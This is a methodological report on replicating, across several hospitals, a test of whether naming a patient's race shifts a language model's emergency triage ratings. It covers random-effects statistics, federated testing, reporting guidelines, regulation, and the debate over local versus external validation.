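Testing for unequal accuracy would take far more patients, because each group must be large enough to assess separately. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that predicts deaths among MIMIC-III patients. Asian patients made up 2% of the data, and about 13% of all patients died. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome. If a hospital had the same share of Asian patients and they died at that average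 rate, it would need about 38,000 patients to include 100 Asian patients who died (100 / (0.02 × 0.13)).

The model would assess both versions of every case five times, in random order. This would take 10,000 requests per hospital for each form of the case. At two seconds per request, a single machine would finish these in under six hours.

The team can measure the net gap without a reference answer, but would need one to learn whether the race word makes triage better or worse. The local reference would be the level that the hospital's own nurse assigned, and these levels may contain many errors. Roller and colleagues checked triage labels from a German emergency department by hand and judged about 30% of them false.

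The common reference could be death or an emergency life-saving procedure within 24 hours, though both would be rare. Admission to intensive care would be a poor choice because the threshold depends on how many beds a hospital has free. Nurses at all ten hospitals could also triage the 100 invented cases to show how far local habits differ.

Comparing the model with both a local reference (the nurses' ratings) and a common one (patient deaths) could show whether the nurses had underestimated how urgent some Black patients were. If stating these patients' race made the model agree less with the nurses but predict deaths better, that would suggest they had. Banerjee and colleagues also used both kinds of reference for their X-ray reports.

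The team would publish each hospital's results, including the number of changes in each direction, the instability floor and the accuracy against both references. The number of hospitals with significant results would be a poor guide to whether the hospitals differ. Suppose one hospital has a gap of 2.5 points and another has a gap of 1.5, each with a standard error of 1 point. Only the first gap is significant at the usual level, but the two differ by 1 point with a standard error of 1.4, which is no evidence of a real difference. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, describes comparing results by their significance as extremely misleading in its chapter on combining studies.

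### Why hospitals count more than patients

A random-effects model treats the result at each hospital as the sum of three parts:

measured gap = average gap across hospitals + this hospital's difference from the average + sampling error

Sampling error comes from testing a limited number of patients, so it shrinks as a hospital tests more of them. The hospital's difference from the average does not shrink, because it reflects the hospital's real patients, notes and habits. Statisticians write the standard deviation of these differences as τ (tau) and the sampling error at each hospital as σ (sigma). With k hospitals of equal size, the error around the average gap is:

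√((τ² + σ²) / k)

In an invented example, the between-hospital variation is 3 points and the sampling error is 1 point per hospital. That sampling error is realistic for 1,000 cases. If the race word changes 10% of decisions, as it did for some models in the Boston study, and the net gap is 2 points, the sampling error is √((0.10 − 0.02²) / 1,000), or about 1 percentage point.

With 1,000 patients at one hospital, the error around the average is √(9 + 1) = 3.2 points. Testing 10,000 patients there cuts σ² from 1 to 0.1, which lowers the error only to √(9 + 0.1) = 3.0. Spreading the same 10,000 patients over ten hospitals lowers it to √((9 + 1) / 10) = 1.0.

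The advantage depends on how much hospitals really vary:

| Between-hospital variation | One hospital, 1,000 cases | One hospital, 10,000 cases | Ten hospitals, 1,000 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 point | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 points | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

If every hospital had the same true gap, 10,000 Boston patients would be as informative as 10,000 patients from ten cities. Nobody can assume this in advance, and the triage audits so far cover too few hospitals to estimate how much the gap varies between them.

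Now suppose the ten hospitals have an average gap of 2 points. A 95% prediction interval gives the range in which the true gap at an eleventh, similar hospital would probably fall. Cochrane's formula is:

average ± t × √(τ² + error of the average²)

The multiplier t allows for uncertainty about τ and is 2.26 with ten hospitals. The interval is therefore 2 ± 2.26 × √(9 + 1), or −5.2 to 9.2 points. An eleventh hospital could have a gap several times the average, or one that favours White patients. An older version of the formula, proposed in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, uses a slightly larger multiplier and gives −5.3 to 9.3 points.

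Adding hospitals would narrow this range only up to a point. Even if researchers knew the average and τ exactly, the range would be 2 ± 1.96 × 3, or −3.9 to 7.9, because hospitals differ. To predict the gap at a particular hospital more precisely, they would need to know what causes the differences, such as the share of patients on the border between two triage levels.

Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, propose also reporting the share of comparable settings in which an effect would be helpful or harmful. In the example, a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 puts about 25% of hospitals below zero, where the gap would be in the other direction. This share is easier to act on than a range.

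The average and its error can hide how much results vary. Higgins and colleagues compared eight real trials of a treatment, whose results showed no sign of varying, with 80 invented trials whose results varied widely. Both sets gave the same average and error. But a doctor could expect about the same effect anywhere based on the real trials, and almost any effect based on the invented ones.

Van Calster and colleagues report results for a model that predicts whether hospital patients with COVID-19 will die, using 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63, only moderately better than chance, to 0.87. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but in a new group that number could be from 23 to 189.

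Two or three hospitals are too few to measure variation. With two hospitals, the multiplier t rises from 2.26 to 12.71, and the prediction interval becomes too wide to be useful. Cochrane encourages prediction intervals with about five or more studies. Even then, the method assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution, which would be wrong if, for example, most hospitals had no gap and two had a large one. Publishing every hospital's result lets readers check that assumption.

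Pooling all the patients as if they came from one large hospital would wrongly treat the variation between hospitals as zero and understate the error in the example as 0.3 points instead of 1.0. This kind of mistake is common in medicine. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had assumed a single common effect, and in 26 of them the results may have varied moderately or greatly between studies.

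### Running the test without moving records

The research team should plan to send the test to each hospital, because few hospitals would send 1,000 patient records to an outside team. Each hospital would run the model, instructions and scoring program on its own machines and return only a table of counts, such as 60 cases where the Black version was rated more urgent, 40 where the White version was, and 900 with no difference. These counts are enough to calculate the net gap of 2 percentage points and its sampling error.

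Counts from very small groups can still reveal something about a patient, so hospitals would replace low numbers with "fewer than ten". The model's written explanations should also stay at the hospital, because they may repeat details from the record.

Keeping the records at each hospital makes errors harder to find, because outside researchers could not trace a strange result to a mistake such as the program reading Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius. A doctor at each hospital would therefore need to check a sample of cases. The team could publish the code and the invented cases, but outside researchers could not reproduce the full analysis as they can with MIMIC.

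Common data formats reduce the work of preparing cases. The best known, OMOP (the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership model), puts diagnoses, drugs and measurements into the same tables with the same codes at every hospital, so one program can find the first blood pressure reading of each visit at all of them. OMOP cannot supply information that a hospital never recorded, such as a pain score, and it does not standardise the wording of notes. Each hospital would still need someone who knows the local records to check that the program has picked the right entries.

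Legal agreements would probably take longer than the computing. Each hospital would need approval or an exemption from its ethics committee, and a contract covering who may see the results and whether the team may name the hospital. The team should settle the contract before the test, and the terms should not let a hospital withdraw its results after seeing them. If hospitals with large gaps could drop out, the published average gap would be too low.

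Companies rarely let hospitals copy proprietary models, so each hospital would have to send its cases to the company's service under its own privacy contract. Hospitals that already have such contracts may well be larger and richer than the rest, which would narrow the sample. A company could also withdraw the model version before the last hospital had run it. The team could avoid this by completing all the contracts first and then running the test at every hospital within a few weeks.

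An open model avoids both difficulties, since every hospital can keep an identical copy, but it has to run on the weakest machine in the study. Roller and colleagues chose their methods partly to suit the hardware at the sites that held the data. A practical replication would use one open model at every hospital and add a commercial model where the contracts allow.

Scoring the net gap takes almost no effort, but producing the references takes staff time. If three nurses at each of ten hospitals triage the 100 invented cases, they make 3,000 judgments, which take 150 hours at three minutes each. Having two nurses at each hospital re-triage 200 local cases would take another 200 hours.

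Using only one nurse per hospital would save money, but the team could not tell the hospital's habits from the nurse's own. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. Banerjee and colleagues kept their costs down by giving two doctors 120 reports each, plus ten more each to check how well they agreed.

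### Existing multi-hospital resources

Several projects already bring together data from more than one hospital, but none tests the same change in a patient's description at each hospital.

| Resource | What it offers | What it lacks for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MAIDA | Chest X-ray reports from hospitals in several countries | Open access; triage records |
| ReXGradient | 10,000 X-ray studies from 67 US sites | Other countries; triage records |
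| DRAGON | Reports from five Dutch care centres | Other languages; tests of bias |
| MedHELM | Dozens of medical benchmarks in one framework | The same task at several hospitals |

The MAIDA initiative collects chest X-rays from hospitals around the world. Banerjee and colleagues used reports that MAIDA's partners supplied from six countries, mostly from emergency departments and intensive care units. A replication needs this variety of countries and writing styles. However, the dataset is private, and some of the reports reached the researchers only in translation, which removes part of the difference between languages.

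ReXGradient is the private test set behind the *ReXrank* leaderboard, whose team runs the models that developers submit. It covers 7,004 patients, or about 105 per site. Having many sites helps make up for the small number of patients at each. In the triage example, 105 cases would give a sampling error of about 3 points at each site, but the error around the average of 67 sites would be 0.5 points. That is half the error of the ten-hospital design, with fewer patients in total. This assumes that the sites vary independently. Sites that share an owner or a group of radiologists would add less information.

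DRAGON is a benchmark of 28 tasks on Dutch clinical reports, mostly about extracting information such as a diagnosis or the size of a tumour. Developers submit a model to an online platform and receive scores, but never the test reports. The same arrangement would work for a bias test, and DRAGON shows that several hospitals can agree to it. All its hospitals are in one country, though, and extracting a stated fact is quite different from judging how urgently a patient needs care.

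MedHELM, a Stanford-led project, runs many models through the same software on tasks ranging from answering patients' messages to writing notes, which makes the models easy to compare. But each benchmark generally has its own source of data, so a difference between two benchmarks could come from either the task or the hospital. A replication could reuse the software and add the same triage test with data from each of ten hospitals.

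### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is the main reporting guideline for this kind of study. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain types of study. Authors should state the model's version and the last date of its training, how they wrote the prompts, and settings such as temperature. For a closed model, they should also give the date they ran it. If people labelled the data, authors should report how many did so, their backgrounds, how much of the data more than one person labelled, and how well they agreed.

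Authors who use data from more than one hospital should explain whether they prepared it in the same way at each. If they evaluate a model on patient records, they should also describe the patients from each source separately, with dates and numbers.

A study could meet all these requirements and still publish only an average result, because the performance item requires results on the measures chosen in advance but doesn't specifically require them for each hospital. The items on publishing a protocol and registering the study apply only to tests within clinical care, so a replication on stored records would be exempt. The team should do both anyway, because choosing a measure after seeing ten hospitals' results would give it many ways to find an effect.

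Studies often leave out basic information that a replication needs. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 studies on kidney medicine against the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline. Many omitted details of the model or the prompts, and few dealt with fairness or bias. A team replicating a study without its full prompts would have to guess at them, and could not tell whether a different result came from the hospital or from the guess.

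Regulators ask whether a product's data suit the place where people will use it. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance recommending that companies test medical devices that use AI on data that represent the intended patients, and examine performance in subgroups. FDA guidance, draft or final, is not legally binding.

The European Union's AI Act is law, and its Article 10 is more explicit about place. The data used to train and test a high-risk system must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom it will be used. They must also take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which it will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. A company selling a triage model in Portugal would have difficulty meeting that standard with records from Boston alone. But the article doesn't require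 a separate test at every hospital or set a minimum number of hospitals.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for emergency triage systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, the rules for AI in medical devices are not yet in force in late 2026. Roller and colleagues point to Article 13 of the Act, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe its performance for specific groups where appropriate. Hospitals could use that information to decide which groups to check first.

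### Should local validation replace the search for general results?

Some researchers think hospitals should worry less about whether a model works elsewhere. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious infection in hospital. It works well at hospital A, which has a programme to control antibiotic use, and badly at hospital B, which has none. They argue that hospital A should keep using the model, since its failure at B doesn't harm A's patients. Leo Celi, a co-author, works at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital whose records make up MIMIC.

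They also argue that a model that ignores local practice in order to work everywhere may do worse at each hospital, because information about local practice often helps predict what will happen to a patient. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* supports this view with evidence from intensive care, where simple models trained only on a hospital's own data often beat complex models trained elsewhere.

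In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the patients a model will serve. They would find it suspicious if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients and care differ so much between the three. They want each hospital to test a model on its own past records, then run it in "silent mode", where staff record its output but don't use it. The hospital would adjust the model if necessary and repeat the tests for as long as the model was in use.

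There is a strong case for repeating the tests over time. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, which researchers tested on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the model predicted a death rate of 5.6% and the true rate was 4.1%. By 2011, the predicted rate had risen to 7.6% and the true rate had fallen to 2.8%. A successful test in 2001, however many hospitals it covered, would not have protected patients from the larger error in 2011.

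But Van Calster and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same problem. They agree that no model is ever finally validated, and they recommend a local test before a hospital starts using one. They also want researchers to test promising models at many places to show how much performance varies. They object mainly to a single external validation, which some journals require, because authors may pick a setting where their model happens to do well. (Their article is not a reply to Youssef and colleagues, who published eight months later and cite it.)

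A model can perform well in a local test for the wrong reasons. Van Calster and colleagues cite one that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78 on new patients from the same sites. When researchers matched patients on age, pain and similar traits, and on scanner type and X-ray priority, the AUC fell to 0.52, close to guessing. The model had relied largely on who got which kind of X-ray. Local tests would have kept giving good results until the hospital bought a new scanner or changed how it ordered X-rays. Futoma and colleagues recognise this danger and want developers to find out why a model works, which is easier with results from hospitals that differ.

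For bias, local testing has a more basic limit, because many hospitals are too small to measure a modest gap. Suppose a hospital tests 110 patients and finds a net gap of 8 points, with a sampling error of 3. The random-effects model offers a way to combine this with results from elsewhere. Higgins and colleagues give the weight for the average across hospitals as:

σ² / (σ² + τ²)

With τ also at 3 points, the weight on the average from other hospitals is 9 / (9 + 9), or one half. If that average is 2 points, the best estimate for this hospital is halfway between 2 and 8, or 5 points. If the hospital tested 1,000 patients, the weight would fall to one tenth, and a measured gap of 8 points would give an estimate of 7.4. Without results from other hospitals, the small hospital would have only its own imprecise figure.

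The two sides are also partly answering different questions. A hospital manager wants to know whether one model is safe to use on the hospital's own patients this year, and a good local test answers that most directly. A researcher who reports that language models give more urgent triage to Black patients makes a claim about models and patients in general, which no single hospital can confirm. Futoma and colleagues accept this when they write that data from several centres are the only way to establish whether a model works at a new institution.

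Other writers would base the amount of testing on the intended use. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) accepts local tests for a tool that one hospital will use, followed by a silent trial if its predictions will affect care, and calls for tests at other institutions if the tool is meant for wider use. *Targeted validation* considers a model intended for every hospital in the United Kingdom. Researchers would test it in each hospital, which could then use it as it is or adjust it first. The combined results would show how much performance varies and where to look for the causes. These local tests would also serve as the multi-centre study, provided that the hospitals follow one protocol and publish their results.
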